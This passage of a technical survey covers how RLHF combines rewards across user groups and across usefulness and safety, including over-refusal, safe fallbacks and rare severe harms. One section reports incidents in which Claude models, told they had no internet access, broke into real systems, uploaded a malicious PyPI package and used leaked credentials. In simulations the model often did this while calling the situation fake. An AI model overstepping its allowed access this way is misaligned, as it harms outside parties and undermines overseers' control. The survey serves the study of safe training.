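The maximin version learned its reward models from equal groups, so the second row is the fair comparison. Compared with that row, the second group gained eight, two and three points, and the first group lost nothing. With only 50 test prompts, the smaller gains could be due to chance.

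Maximin also needs an accurate reward model for the group it is meant to protect. Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz (2026), in *SharedRep-RLHF*, repeated the film-review test with smaller minorities and found that the minority did clearly worse than the majority until it made up about 20% of the data. Each group's reward model is trained only on that group's comparisons, so its error shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons. *SharedRep-RLHF* instead learns a set of shared features from everyone's data and uses each group's data only to weight those features. This raised win rates by up to 20% over the earlier method.

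Training can take less compute if a policy for each group already exists. Wang, Gui and colleagues (2025) prove in *MPO* that, with suitably normalized rewards, the maximin policy is a weighted product of the groups' policies. For example, suppose one group's policy gives three responses probabilities of 60%, 35% and 5%, and the other group's policy gives them 5%, 35% and 60%. With equal weights, the product gives about 25%, 50% and 25%, so the second response, a compromise, becomes the most likely. In their experiments, this method did about as well as or better than the earlier maximin method, with much less compute.

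Other work lets the developer choose the rule. Zhong and colleagues, cited earlier, record which party made each comparison, learn all the parties' rewards together, and then maximize the sum, product or minimum of those rewards. The learned rewards are uncertain, so the researchers judge each policy by the lowest welfare consistent with the data, and they prove bounds on how far the result can fall short. *Projection Optimization* (Xiong and Singh, 2025) covers the other power means and lets each group combine goals such as safety and helpfulness in its own way. It also offers a different aim, called consensus, in which each group has a region of acceptable results and training moves the policy toward the area where all the regions overlap.

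These methods need good data from every group, which costs money. Ding and colleagues study whose true answers to buy when an AI model predicts the rest. They prove that maximizing average accuracy can leave one group badly represented even when the budget could meet every group's needs. Suitable group weights fix this. In their tests, policies trained only on AI predictions matched people's preferences less well than policies trained only on true answers. Buying true answers for 20% of comparisons, with priority for a designated group and for poorly predicted people, closed 75 to 86% of that gap. The people in these tests were synthetic characters, so the savings with real users may differ.

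### Serving each opinion in proportion

Suppose 51% of users prefer one answer and 49% prefer another. Without a penalty on drift, both RLHF and NLHF always give the first answer. If 2% of users switch to preferring the second, both methods always give the second. Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, propose making the probability of each answer at least a fixed fraction of the share of users who like it best.

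The simplest rule of this kind is random dictatorship, which picks a random user and gives that user's favorite answer. Pooled comparisons aren't enough to implement it, because two populations with different favorites can produce identical comparison data. But the data do limit how many people can have each answer as their favorite. People prefer their favorite answer to every rival, so an answer that wins only 30% of its comparisons with some rival can be the favorite of at most 30% of people. Kim and colleagues work out which shares of favorites are possible and build a policy that gives answers with probabilities close to those shares.

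Proportional answers meet Diamond's objection, since every group has a chance of getting the answer it prefers. But they lower average satisfaction. If 80% of users want one answer and 20% want another, a proportional policy satisfies the person asking 68% of the time, compared with 80% for always giving the majority's answer. Proportional policies also don't take second choices into account. If two equal groups each value their own favorite at 1, the other's at 0 and a compromise at 0.8, a proportional policy never gives the compromise, so each group averages 0.5 instead of 0.8. If 2% of users want abusive answers, a fully proportional policy must give abusive answers 2% of the time.

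### When each user can get a different answer

Much of the conflict comes from giving everyone the same policy. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider two equally common types of user who prefer opposite responses. Each type values its preferred response at 1 and the other at 0. Any policy that is the same for both types has an average utility of 0.5, but a policy that can depend on the user's type can reach 1.

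A user belongs to several overlapping groups, such as teachers, beginners and people who have asked for short answers. Training a policy for every combination would split the data too finely. Brodkey and colleagues propose a method that keeps one mix of responses per group, combines the mixes of the groups a user belongs to, and updates those groups' mixes after the user's single comparison. With enough data, it achieves the best possible distortion bound in every group at once, and the distortion approaches 1 in groups whose members share a favorite response. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees. In the worst-served group, the best single mix of coffees was 1.08 times as good as the method's choices, compared with 1.28 times as good as NLHF's.

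Small groups are again at a disadvantage, because the error for each group shrinks only with the square root of the number of its members in the data. If the visible information about users doesn't predict their tastes, personalization gains nothing in the worst case. Personalization also can't settle disagreements about responses that affect other people. Wojtowicz and colleagues study preferences about who should receive a donated kidney, where users can't all get the answer they prefer. For the comments on drafts, though, a setting that lets users choose between blunt and gentle feedback would be better than any of the three rules.

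### Incentives to misreport

People who know that their answers shape the model may answer strategically. Siththaranjan and colleagues note that Borda count is vulnerable to this. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses X, Y, Z and 40% rank them Y, X, Z. X beats Y 60% of the time and Z always, for an average of 80%, while Y averages 70%. If the 40% falsely rank X last, X's average falls to 60% and Y wins.

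Under all three welfare rules, a group can get a style it prefers by misreporting its preferences. In the writing example, maximin selects the gentle style, but it selects the blunt style if group 1 claims that the balanced and gentle styles are worth only 0.20 to it. Under the product rule, group 1 can get the blunt style by falsely claiming to have a fallback worth 0.50. Under the sum, group 2 can replace the blunt style with the balanced one by claiming that blunt comments are worth nothing to it. Paid raters may have little reason to lie like this, but users who organize to influence a public chatbot through their ratings would.

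A procedure is strategyproof if nobody can ever gain by misreporting their preferences. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that this is equivalent to offering each participant a menu of model behaviors that their own report can't enlarge, and then deploying their favorite. Random dictatorship is strategyproof, and so is a separate vote on each question that counts only which side each person is on. Exaggeration has no effect under either procedure because neither uses the strength of anyone's preferences, which the low-income students in the grant example needed to convey. A vote on mentioning the grant would fail by 81 to 19, and random dictatorship would mention it to 19% of users, chosen without regard to who needs it.

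Weaker protections against manipulation leave more room to count how strongly people hold their preferences. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) defines approximate strategyproofness, which lets a person gain at most a small amount ε by misreporting their preferences. Kim and colleagues' condition instead limits groups. A group with population share w can never raise the probability of its favorite answer above γw + 1 − γ, where γ is between 0 and 1. For a group with 10% of the population, the limit is 10% when γ = 1 and 55% when γ = 0.5.

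## Combining usefulness and safety in one response's reward

The rules so far combine scores from different tasks or people. Developers often also score a single response on several criteria, such as usefulness and safety, and add the scores to get its reward. A high usefulness score can then offset a safety failure before developers apply any rule for combining responses or tasks.

Suppose a user asks about taking two medicines together. One reward model scores usefulness and another scores safety, and zero is just acceptable on both. The policy can give three responses:

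| Response | Usefulness | Safety | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reckless: detailed, but omits a dangerous interaction | 6 | −3 | **3** |
| Careful: shorter, with the warning | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Refusal | −2 | 3 | 1 |

The sum of the usefulness and safety scores favors the reckless answer. Reward-model scores have no upper limit, so a high enough usefulness score can make up for any safety failure. Changing the rule for combining tasks doesn't help. If every response on one task is reckless and every response on another is careful, the average rewards are 3 and 2, so maximin would focus on improving the careful task.

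The developer can multiply the safety score by a weight. The careful answer then gets the highest reward only if the weight is between 1.25 and 1.5. The reckless answer still wins if the weight is lower, and the refusal wins if it is higher. A weight slightly too high therefore causes over-refusal, in which the model declines requests it could answer safely. The right range also differs between prompts, so a single weight may not suit them all.

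### Requiring every criterion to be good

Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derive a different sum from a definition of success. A response is good on a criterion if a person would prefer it to a reference response. Under the standard model of comparisons, this has probability σ(r − r₀) = 1/(1 + e^(r₀ − r)), where r and r₀ are the scores of the response and the reference. The derivation has four steps:

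1. The aim is a model that writes like the starting model, given that the response is good. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a response y should be proportional to π₀(y) · P(good | y), where π₀ is the starting model.
2. If training maximizes a reward u minus a drift penalty of strength 1, the best policy gives each response a probability proportional to π₀(y) · e^(u(y)).
3. These match if u = log P(good | y), which is log σ(r − r₀).
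4. With several criteria, the response should be good on all of them. If the judgments are independent once the prompt and response are fixed, the probabilities multiply, so their logarithms add.

The reward is therefore the sum of log σ(r − r₀) over the criteria, which acts like a logical AND. With reference scores of zero, the probability of being good on both criteria is 0.05 for the reckless answer, 0.53 for the careful one and 0.11 for the refusal.

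The log-sigmoid rises almost one for one with the score well below the reference and flattens above it. Raising the reference therefore acts partly like raising a criterion's weight, because it keeps training focused on that criterion for longer. Wang and colleagues used stock refusals as the reference when they trained for harmlessness alone. When they trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, they set the helpfulness reference at an estimated 75th percentile of the starting model's scores on each prompt.

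They tested this on a small PaLM 2 model and counted a response as a win if it beat the starting model's median on both helpfulness and harmlessness. A larger reward model that they hadn't used in training scored the responses. The transformed sum won more often than the best weighted sum of raw scores at every level of drift from the starting model. It also did better when they picked the best of up to 191 samples, a method that leaves little room for exploiting reward-model errors. When they trained for harmlessness alone, the transformation made the model less likely to fall back on telling users to consult a therapist or lawyer.

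One score can still partly offset the other, because the curve is nearly straight below the reference. If the refusal scored −4 on usefulness instead of −2, its probability of being good on both criteria would be 0.02, and the reckless answer would rank above it. A model whose only alternative is a useless refusal could therefore still learn to give reckless answers.

### A soft minimum over criteria

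Montero, Jurczyk and Dhingra (2026), in *RVPO*, penalize disagreement between criteria. Their method first standardizes each criterion across a prompt's rollouts, as GRPO does with the total reward. An earlier method, GDPO, then averages the standardized scores Z. RVPO replaces the average with

−(1/k) log(average over criteria of e^(−kZ)).

This is the entropic objective again, applied to the criteria for one response, so it moves from the mean toward the minimum as k grows. When the criteria's scores Z deviate little from their mean, it is approximately the mean minus kV/2, where V is the variance across criteria. If d is each score's deviation from the mean, the average of e^(−kd) is about 1 + k²V/2. Taking the logarithm and dividing by −k gives about −kV/2, which is added to the mean.

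If the three responses to the medicine question are the only rollouts, their average standardized scores are nearly equal, at −0.01 for the reckless answer, 0.03 for the careful one and −0.02 for the refusal. With k = 2, the soft minimums are −0.99, −0.02 and −0.77, so the method penalizes both the reckless answer and the refusal.

The soft minimum also avoids the flaw of a direct variance penalty, which can lower the reward when one score improves. Suppose a response has standardized scores of 0 on both criteria, and its usefulness score rises to 3. The mean minus the variance falls from 0 to −0.75, while the soft minimum with k = 2 rises from 0 to 0.35.

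The main experiment trained Qwen2.5 models on medical questions. GPT-4o mini graded each answer against 5 to 17 yes-or-no criteria written for that question. The table gives scores on HealthBench, a test of medical answers, averaged over five runs. "Best" is each run's best checkpoint, and "final" is the end of training.

| Method | 3B best | 3B final | 7B best | 7B final | 14B best | 14B final |
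|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One overall score from the grader | 0.167 | 0.072 | 0.196 | 0.160 | 0.242 | 0.143 |
| Average of criteria (GDPO) | 0.178 | 0.111 | 0.192 | 0.022 | 0.207 | 0.042 |
| Minimum | 0.180 | 0.136 | 0.190 | 0.041 | 0.243 | 0.157 |
| Soft minimum (RVPO) | 0.180 | 0.154 | 0.214 | 0.152 | 0.254 | 0.217 |

RVPO's clearest advantage over GDPO is a smaller decline in performance late in training. Its lead at the best checkpoint is less certain. At 14 billion parameters, it beat the minimum and the single overall score by only about 0.01, and its own standard deviation was 0.017. Montero and colleagues also chose the schedule for k using the same kind of data, without a separate development set. The methods scored about the same on a science test, with one run each. In a tool-calling task with two criteria, RVPO learned the required format sooner than GDPO but ended with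 about the same accuracy.

Standardizing has side effects that matter for safety. As with GRPO, if every rollout fails the safety criterion, the failure has no effect on training. Standardizing also cancels any weight already applied to a yes-or-no criterion, because doubling the scores doubles their standard deviation. A criterion labeled "essential" then counts no more than an optional one, unless the developer applies the weights after standardizing. In one run each at 7 billion parameters, a plain average with weights applied after standardizing ended at 0.213, slightly above RVPO's 0.204.

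A low score may also reflect a bad grader. When Montero and colleagues gave one criterion's labels a 50% chance of being flipped, taking the minimum gave that criterion 2.1 times an equal share of the weight, compared with 1.2 times under RVPO.

### Capping average harm

A developer can set a limit on harm instead of choosing a weight. In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) trained a reward model for helpfulness and a separate cost model for harm. Raters compared responses on each criterion and labeled each response harmful or harmless. The labels set the cost model's zero point, so that harmful responses have positive costs and harmless ones have negative costs.

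They would have liked to require a cost of zero or less for every response. Reinforcement learning can't easily guarantee this for everything a model might write, so they capped the average cost instead. Training maximizes

usefulness − λ · cost,

where the multiplier λ is the price of harm. If the average cost is above the cap, the algorithm raises λ. If it is below, the algorithm lowers λ, though never below zero. The developer chooses the cap, and training finds the weight.

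A cap on the average cost still lets safe responses offset unsafe ones. In the medicine example, let the cost be the negative of the safety score, and cap its average at zero. Always giving the careful answer has an average cost of −1 and an average usefulness of 1. Because this is below the cap, the best policy can give the reckless answer a quarter of the time and the careful one otherwise. Its average cost is 0.25 × 3 + 0.75 × (−1) = 0, and its average usefulness is 2.25. At the corresponding multiplier, 1.25, the two answers have equal rewards.

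Dai and colleagues used the method to train a 7-billion-parameter model over three rounds, with people searching for new harmful prompts from the second round on. The share of harmful responses on the test prompts fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, and people rated the final model as more helpful than the original. The researchers also compared the multiplier with seven fixed weights between 0.01 and 100. The extreme weights improved one goal at the expense of the other, and the moderate ones improved both but by less than the multiplier did.

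Peng, Guo and colleagues (2024) call this kind of offsetting "safety compensation" in *Enhancing Safety in Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback via Rectified Policy Optimization*. They started from a model whose average cost was already below the cap, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Further training with the cap on average cost didn't make it safer. Their method, RePO, replaces each cost with max(0, cost), so a safe response earns no credit that could offset an unsafe one.

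This change also reduces the pressure to refuse. The careful answer and the refusal now both have a cost of zero, so the careful answer scores highest at any λ above about 1.67. With ordinary costs, the refusal scored highest once λ passed 1.5. The table compares the two methods.

| Model and method | Change in helpfulness score | Safe responses, cost model | Safe responses, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
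| Alpaca-7B before training | – | 44.0% | 23.7% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | 90.6% | 51.2% |
| RePO | +1.01 | 96.1% | 72.0% |
| Llama3.2-3B before training | – | 41.6% | 22.0% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | 76.7% | 45.9% |
| RePO | +0.16 | 91.5% | 68.6% |

The GPT-4 column is probably the better guide to safety, because the other column's scores come from the cost model that provided the training signal. But GPT-4 scored a different mix of prompts, so the gap between the columns doesn't measure overfitting alone. Both columns count a refusal as safe, so neither measures over-refusal. RePO depends heavily on the cost model being right. If the cost model scores a harmless answer as harmful, a large λ teaches the language model to refuse.

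Other successors to Safe RLHF change the constraint or how training enforces it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) guarantees with high probability that the trained model satisfies its constraint. If the constraint limits an average, safe responses can still offset unsafe ones even when the guarantee holds. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) uses a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes another successor, RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. That paper's own method leaves the model unchanged and trades off usefulness and safety while the model is writing.

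### Ranking a fallback between success and error

Another way to keep usefulness from offsetting poor safety is to sort responses into ranked categories. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives a success a reward of 1, a safe fallback a reward of c, between 0 and 1, and an error a reward of 0. The fallback could be admitting uncertainty, undoing a change or handing over the task. For the medicine question, the careful answer would be a success, the refusal a fallback and the reckless answer an error, however useful its details.

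A response succeeds with probability p_S, falls back with probability p_F and makes an error with probability p_E. The average reward on a prompt is p_S + c · p_F. If an attempt succeeds with probability a, attempting earns a on average and falling back earns c, so the model should fall back when a is below c. This rule suits a finished model, but early in training a may be low on nearly every prompt. With a = 0.2 and c = 0.4, training favors the fallback, so the model stops attempting and never learns to succeed more often. Once it almost always falls back, the gradient is close to zero, so the model keeps falling back.

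Their method, GracefulRL, instead maximizes

(1 − c) log p_S + c log(1 − p_E).

The first term rewards success and the second rewards avoiding errors. As the model gets closer to always falling back, p_S approaches zero and the first term falls toward minus infinity, so the objective still pushes the model to succeed. Suppose 98% of responses are fallbacks, 1% are successes and 1% are errors, with c = 0.4. In a toy policy with one parameter per outcome, the slope of the average reward with respect to the success parameter is 0.006. The slope of the new objective is 0.59, about 100 times as steep.

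This is TailRL's objective for three reward levels, and rollouts share credit in the same way. Successes split 1 − c equally, and successes and fallbacks together split c equally. With c = 0.4 and 2 successes, 6 fallbacks and 8 errors, each success gets 0.6/2 + 0.4/8 = 0.35 and each fallback gets 0.4/8 = 0.05. A success counts seven times as much as a fallback, compared with 2.5 times under the average reward. GracefulRL also adds a small constant to the denominators to reduce noise.

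Arora and colleagues first used mazes in which a safe square is easy to reach but the goal takes up to 50 steps. Hitting a wall or running out of time is an error. With c = 0.4, both GRPO and RLOO soon went to the safe square every time. RLOO did so at every tested c of 0.3 or more. With c = 0.1, RLOO stopped using the safe square, and with c = 0.2 it had some success but soon stopped improving. GracefulRL learned both to reach the goal and to use the safe square. It had more successes and fewer errors than a version of RLOO that kept adjusting c to the current success rate.

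For mathematics, they trained a 4-billion-parameter model at five values of c, with a prompt that stated how cautious to be. On AIME competition problems, raising c from 0 to 0.8 cut the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9% and lowered success by only 3.1 percentage points. Most of the wrong answers became abstentions. The caution also carried over to other subjects. On a test of recognizing unanswerable questions, the model's F1 score, which penalizes both missed and needless abstentions, rose from 0.472 at c = 0.2 to 0.677 at c = 0.8.

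In Minesweeper, the fallback is to avoid mines without finishing the board. A different 4-billion-parameter model gave these results on 500 new puzzles:

| Method | c | Success | Fallback | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MaxRL | 0 | 67.4% | 15.6% | 17.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.25 | 66.0% | 20.6% | 13.4% |
| GracefulRL | 0.5 | 77.4% | 16.6% | 6.0% |
| GracefulRL | 0.75 | 73.6% | 20.8% | 5.6% |
| RLOO | 0.5 | 0% | 100% | 0% |

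Rewarding caution raised success here, perhaps because safe moves lead to boards that are easier to finish. The MaxRL model made most of its errors late in the game, when a risky move was often its only chance of a reward.

The new objective has a different optimum from the average reward, which matters if errors are dangerous. If attempts at a prompt succeed at a fixed rate a below c, the average reward is highest when the model always falls back. The sum of logarithms is highest when the model attempts the prompt a fraction (1 − c)/(1 − a) of the time, which makes its error rate 1 − c. With c = 0.8, the ideal policy is wrong 20% of the time on prompts it can rarely solve. That error rate is acceptable for competition mathematics, but for dangerous medical advice c would have to be very close to 1, which leaves little weight on success. If no rollout succeeds, only the second term has any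 effect, and it favors falling back. The three categories also treat all errors as equally bad, and Arora and colleagues didn't test coding agents or long tasks, where some errors can be much worse than others.

### When criteria interfere during training

In *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment*, Lu and Jiang (2026) rewarded small models for accurate, clear and concise solutions to mathematics problems. They compared nine ways of combining these criteria, including equal weights, a constraint with a multiplier, a smoothed worst case and MGDA, plus one of their own. In 19 of 30 runs they found interference, which they define as one criterion falling well below its peak while another improves. Accuracy was always the criterion that fell.

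Interference depended more on the model than on the method. Eighteen of the 19 cases came from two Qwen2.5 models, and the other came from using equal weights on a Qwen3 model. On the Qwen2.5 model that already followed instructions, nine of the ten methods lowered accuracy from 0.48 to between 0.38 and 0.46, and the tenth hardly changed the model. On the other Qwen2.5 model, accuracy reached 0.535 when it was the only training criterion, but only 0.359 when all three criteria had equal weights.

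Lu and Jiang show that a small training step raises a criterion if, among the model's responses to the same prompt, that criterion tends to be higher when the combined score is higher. The criterion changes by approximately the step size times its covariance with the combined score, averaged over prompts. Suppose half the responses are correct but long and untidy, so they score 1 on accuracy and 0 on both clarity and conciseness. The other half are wrong but short and tidy, so they score 0 on accuracy and 1 on both clarity and conciseness. If the combined score is the sum, the correct responses get 1 and the wrong ones get 2. The covariance between accuracy and the combined score is then −0.25, so training makes wrong answers more common.

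This explains only some of the declines. In the mathematics runs, the covariance for accuracy was almost never negative, yet accuracy still fell from its peak. The gradients for the three criteria didn't conflict much either, so methods for removing such conflicts had little to correct. The conciseness reward may be partly responsible. A response earned it by being shorter than the average of all training responses so far, so the threshold fell as responses shrank, and a better combination rule can't fully make up for that.

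The paper's own method, COVER, raises a criterion's weight when its covariance falls below a target. With the highest target, final accuracy on the second Qwen2.5 model rose from 0.358 to 0.435, but conciseness fell from 0.959 to 0.859. On a 7-billion-parameter model, the same target didn't reliably prevent accuracy from collapsing.

The methods can fail in different ways on an instruction-following task. The task measures helpfulness only by word count, with no added reward beyond 150 words, so helpfulness conflicts directly with conciseness.

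| Method | Helpfulness | Instructions followed | Conciseness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.715 | 0.693 | 0.904 |
| Constraint with multiplier | 0.736 | 0.755 | 0.582 |
| Smoothed worst case | 0.000 | 0.241 | 1.000 |
| MGDA | 1.000 | 0.541 | 0.959 |
| COVER | 0.729 | 0.714 | 0.890 |

The constrained method missed its conciseness target of 0.85, and the smoothed worst case produced one-token responses. Equal weights and COVER kept a reasonable balance, though helpfulness ended slightly below where it had started. Both failed on a summarization task. With equal weights, summaries shrank from 44 tokens to about 4, and the share of the reference summary they covered fell from 0.24 to 0.05. COVER ended at the same level because it raised the weight on coverage too slowly to stop the collapse.

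Lu and Jiang also included a safety dataset, but its results can't show which method best protects safety. They measured harmlessness with a toxic-language classifier, which doesn't detect polite compliance with a dangerous request. The model also already scored 0.999 before training.

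## What each objective does about rare harmful behavior

A harmlessness score of 0.999 means that one response in 1,000 is harmful. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million requests a day gives 100,000 harmful answers. If training cut the rate to one in a million, the service would still give 100 a day. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) warn in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that rare but severe failures can matter in practice once enough people use a model.

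Some harms are rare only because the situation that triggers them is rare. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic describes four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during security exercises. Each model had to break into a practice machine and retrieve secret text. Each was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials leaked from one of them to enter a security company's database.

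The four incidents consisted of seven runs. A search of about 481 million transcripts found no others as severe, so the rate was about one run in 70 million. But when Anthropic recreated the situation in a simulation, using an exercise with no legitimate solution, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs. Neither figure is a rate for ordinary use, because the transcripts covered many unrelated tasks and the simulation used an automated auditor that was trying to draw out bad behavior. In every harmful simulated run, the model had also described at least part of the situation as fake. Still, a behavior too rare to affect an average can be a model's usual response to one unusual situation.

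### One comparison under every rule

Suppose a model's coding responses all succeed except for a fraction e that are harmful, such as programs that delete the user's files. The grader scores these as ordinary failures. The developer can use the remaining training time either to cut e from one in 1,000 to one in a million or to raise the success rate on another, weaker task from 0.100 to 0.101.

Under the mean rule with equal unit weights, cutting the harm counts about as much as improving the weak task, because the first raises coding success by 0.000999 and the second raises success on the weak task by 0.001. Under the log rule, cutting the harm adds log(0.999999/0.999) = 0.0010 and improving the weak task adds log(0.101/0.100) = 0.00995, so cutting the harm counts about a tenth as much. Maximin gives cutting the harm no value, because coding isn't the worst task. The table gives the ratio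 between the two improvements for other rules.

| Rule | Value of cutting the harm, relative to improving the weak task |
|---|---|
| Mean | 1.0 |
| Log | 0.10 |
| Power mean with q = −1 | 0.01 |
| Entropic objective over tasks, t = 5 | 0.01 |
| Maximin | 0 |
| pass@16 | practically 0 |
| GRPO, unlimited rollouts | 18 |
| GRPO, 16 rollouts | 1.4 |

Most of these rules give more weight to weak tasks, so they give little weight to the last few failures on a strong one. GRPO is the exception because its weight rises again near a success rate of 1. This happens whether or not the failures are harmful, so GRPO would give the same priority to the last wrong answers in simple arithmetic.

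### Tail measures and severity

Since harmful responses are the worst ones, a developer might expect CVaR over individual responses to focus on them. But as with any pass-or-fail score, the result depends only on the overall failure rate. If a harmful response has a loss of 1 and every other response a loss of 0, harmful responses make up a fraction e/α of the tail, or all of it if e is at least α, so

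CVaR = min(1, e/α).

When α is above e, CVaR only rescales the average loss, which has the same effect as a larger step size. When α is below e, CVaR stays at 1 despite small improvements.

This changes if harm counts as worse than ordinary failure. Suppose a harmful response has a loss of 100, an ordinary failure has a loss of 1, and 10% of responses are ordinary failures. Under the mean rule, cutting the rate of harmful responses from one in 1,000 to one in a million now lowers the average loss by 0.0999, about as much as raising an ordinary task's success rate by 10 percentage points. But the remaining harm adds only 0.0001 to the average loss, so the mean rule gives little reason to reduce it further.

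If α lies between the harm rate and the total failure rate, the tail contains every harmful response and fills up with ordinary failures. CVaR is then

(100e + (α − e))/α = 1 + 99e/α.

| Tail level α | CVaR, harm rate of 1 in 1,000 | CVaR, harm rate of 1 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 0.05 | 2.98 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 10.9 | 1.01 |
| 0.001 | 100 | 1.10 |
| 0.0001 | 100 | 1.99 |

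At α = 0.5, CVaR is just the mean divided by α. It gives harm extra priority only once α falls below the total failure rate of about 0.1. For a harm rate of one in a million to matter as much as the ordinary failures in the tail, α has to be about 0.0001. But starting with α that small would fail if the harm rate were still one in 1,000, because CVaR would stay at 100 until the rate fell below one in 10,000.

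The formula 1 + 99e/α doesn't contain the ordinary failure rate. In this range, a model that replaced all its useful answers with refusals would keep the same CVaR, so the developer needs to add the mean or some other reward for usefulness.

For individual responses, the entropic objective depends on the average of e^(t × loss), where e is the base of the natural logarithm. If a harmful response has a loss of 100 and an ordinary failure has a loss of 1, removing one harmful response lowers this average as much as removing (e^(100t) − 1)/(e^t − 1) ordinary failures. This ratio is 100 when t is close to 0, 171 at t = 0.01, about 2,900 at t = 0.05 and about 210,000 at t = 0.1. If one response in a million is harmful and one in ten is an ordinary failure, removing all the harmful responses lowers the average as much as removing all the ordinary failures at t = 0.092. If harmful responses were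 no more severe than ordinary failures, the ratio would be 1 at every t.

### The sampling limit

This arithmetic assumes that the developer knows the harm rate, but during training it can only be estimated from samples. A run of 1,000 steps with 256 prompts per step and 16 rollouts per prompt draws 4,096,000 responses, so a harm with a probability of one in a million appears about four times. The chance that the harm never appears is 66% if its probability is one in 10 million, and 99.6% if it is one in a billion. If it never appears, its sampled gradient is zero under every rule, because the rules only change how much each sampled response counts.

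The most cautious objectives can give too much weight to a rare harm when it does appear. Each step draws 4,096 responses, so a one-in-a-million harm appears in about one step in 244. Under the entropic objective with t = 0.1, a single response labeled harmful, correctly or not, would get about 84% of the weight in that step's update.

Training also slows down as the harm becomes rarer. Suppose a single parameter, the log-odds of the harmful response, controls the harm rate. Under the mean rule, the gradient for this parameter is proportional to the harm rate, and so is the effect of changing the parameter on the harm rate. The harm rate therefore falls at a speed proportional to its own square, so its inverse grows by the same amount at every step. Reducing the harm rate from 0.1 to 0.001 raises the inverse from 10 to 1,000, while reducing it from 0.001 to one in a million raises the inverse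 from 1,000 to 1,000,000 and takes about 1,000 times as many steps. In a real model, many responses share parameters, so training on other examples can speed up the decline in the harm rate or undo it.

A graded score can get around the sampling limit. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) finds that a sufficiently dense and accurate reward, one that scores partial progress, can teach behaviors that the starting model almost never produces. The same should apply to unlearning a harm if the score measures how close the model comes to it. In their password experiments, Schwarzer and Niekum used the probability that the model would reveal the password as the score, which provides a gradient even if no sampled response leaks it. They could do this because they knew exactly which words would count as a failure, but for most serious harms, nobody can list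 all the harmful responses in advance.

### Low-stakes and high-stakes failures

Whether a developer needs to take such extensive measures depends on how much damage the model can do before anyone corrects it. The alignment researcher Paul Christiano calls a situation low-stakes if a small number of decisions can never matter much, so that only average behavior over a long period counts. That period has to be much longer than the time needed to collect new data and retrain the model.

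Suppose one decision can cause a loss of at most ρ, the model makes k decisions before retraining takes effect, and it makes T decisions in all. For the low-stakes case, Christiano wants the model's total loss, compared with a well-aligned model, to grow no faster than ρk√T. Quadrupling the number of decisions only doubles this limit, so the allowed loss per decision shrinks. Ordinary training on the average can achieve this if the loss function is convex and the reward measures the value of each decision correctly. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so for them the argument is only heuristic.

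In this setting, deployment exposes rare failures more often than training does, which gives the developer a chance to correct them. At 100 million requests a day, a one-in-a-million harm appears 100 times a day, compared with four times in the whole training run. If the harm is an insulting reply and someone reports it, the developer can add those cases to the training data. But if it is a deleted customer database, 100 customers lose their data on the first day. The bound doesn't help here, because ρk is too large compared with everything the model is supposed to achieve.

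Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. If people can't recognize that small decisions are harmful, the reward will be wrong and retraining will reinforce the mistake, so many such decisions can add up to serious damage.

*Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability* (Ziegler, Nix and colleagues, 2022) studies a model that has to perform its task well on average and also avoid even one catastrophic failure after release. If each of n requests independently has a probability e of causing such a failure, the probability of no failures is (1 − e)^n. With 100 million requests, a 90% chance of no failures requires e to be about one in a billion. At that rate, a training run of 4 million responses would almost certainly contain no failures.

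### Weights, separate units and oversampling

A severity weight is the simplest remedy, and it suits low-stakes harms. In the one-parameter example, a weight of 100 makes the harm rate fall 100 times as fast on average. But it doesn't make the harm appear more often, so the updates also become noisier. *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* also points out that including acceptable behavior in the performance score guarantees only average behavior, and only as long as inputs resemble those in training. If one prompt in 10,000 triggers a harm during training but users send such prompts 100 times as often, the harm becomes 100 times as common. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) notes that people who try to bypass a model's safeguards can cause such a shift.

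Making harm a unit of its own protects its share of the weight, but the developer also has to define that unit narrowly. A broad unit such as "avoids harmful code" would have a success rate of 0.999, so it would get no priority under maximin and hardly any under the log rule. Suppose one coding prompt in 500 triggers the harm, and half of the responses to those prompts are harmful, which gives the overall rate of one in 1,000. A unit containing only those prompts has a success rate of 0.50. Cutting the overall harm rate to one in a million raises this to 0.9995. Under the log rule, that gain counts about 70 times as much as the improvement on the weak task, while the same cut in harm measured on the broad unit counts only a tenth as much.

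This works only if the harm is concentrated in prompts that someone can identify. If every prompt carries the same small risk, the developer can instead minimize the logarithm of the harm rate. Every thousandfold cut, such as from one in 1,000 to one in a million, then lowers the objective by the same amount, log 1,000 = 6.9. The developer should therefore choose a rate at which to stop, or training will continue to reduce usefulness for ever smaller reductions in harm.

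Oversampling addresses the lack of examples. Suppose the triggering prompts make up one in 10,000 requests and 1% of the responses to them are harmful, so the overall harm rate is one in a million. If the developer raises these prompts' share of training to 10%, the run described above contains about 4,100 harmful responses instead of four. To keep the original objective, the developer multiplies the gradient from each of these prompts by the group's true share of requests divided by its share of training, which is 1/1,000. Chaudhary and colleagues' gradient for CVaR includes a ratio of this kind.

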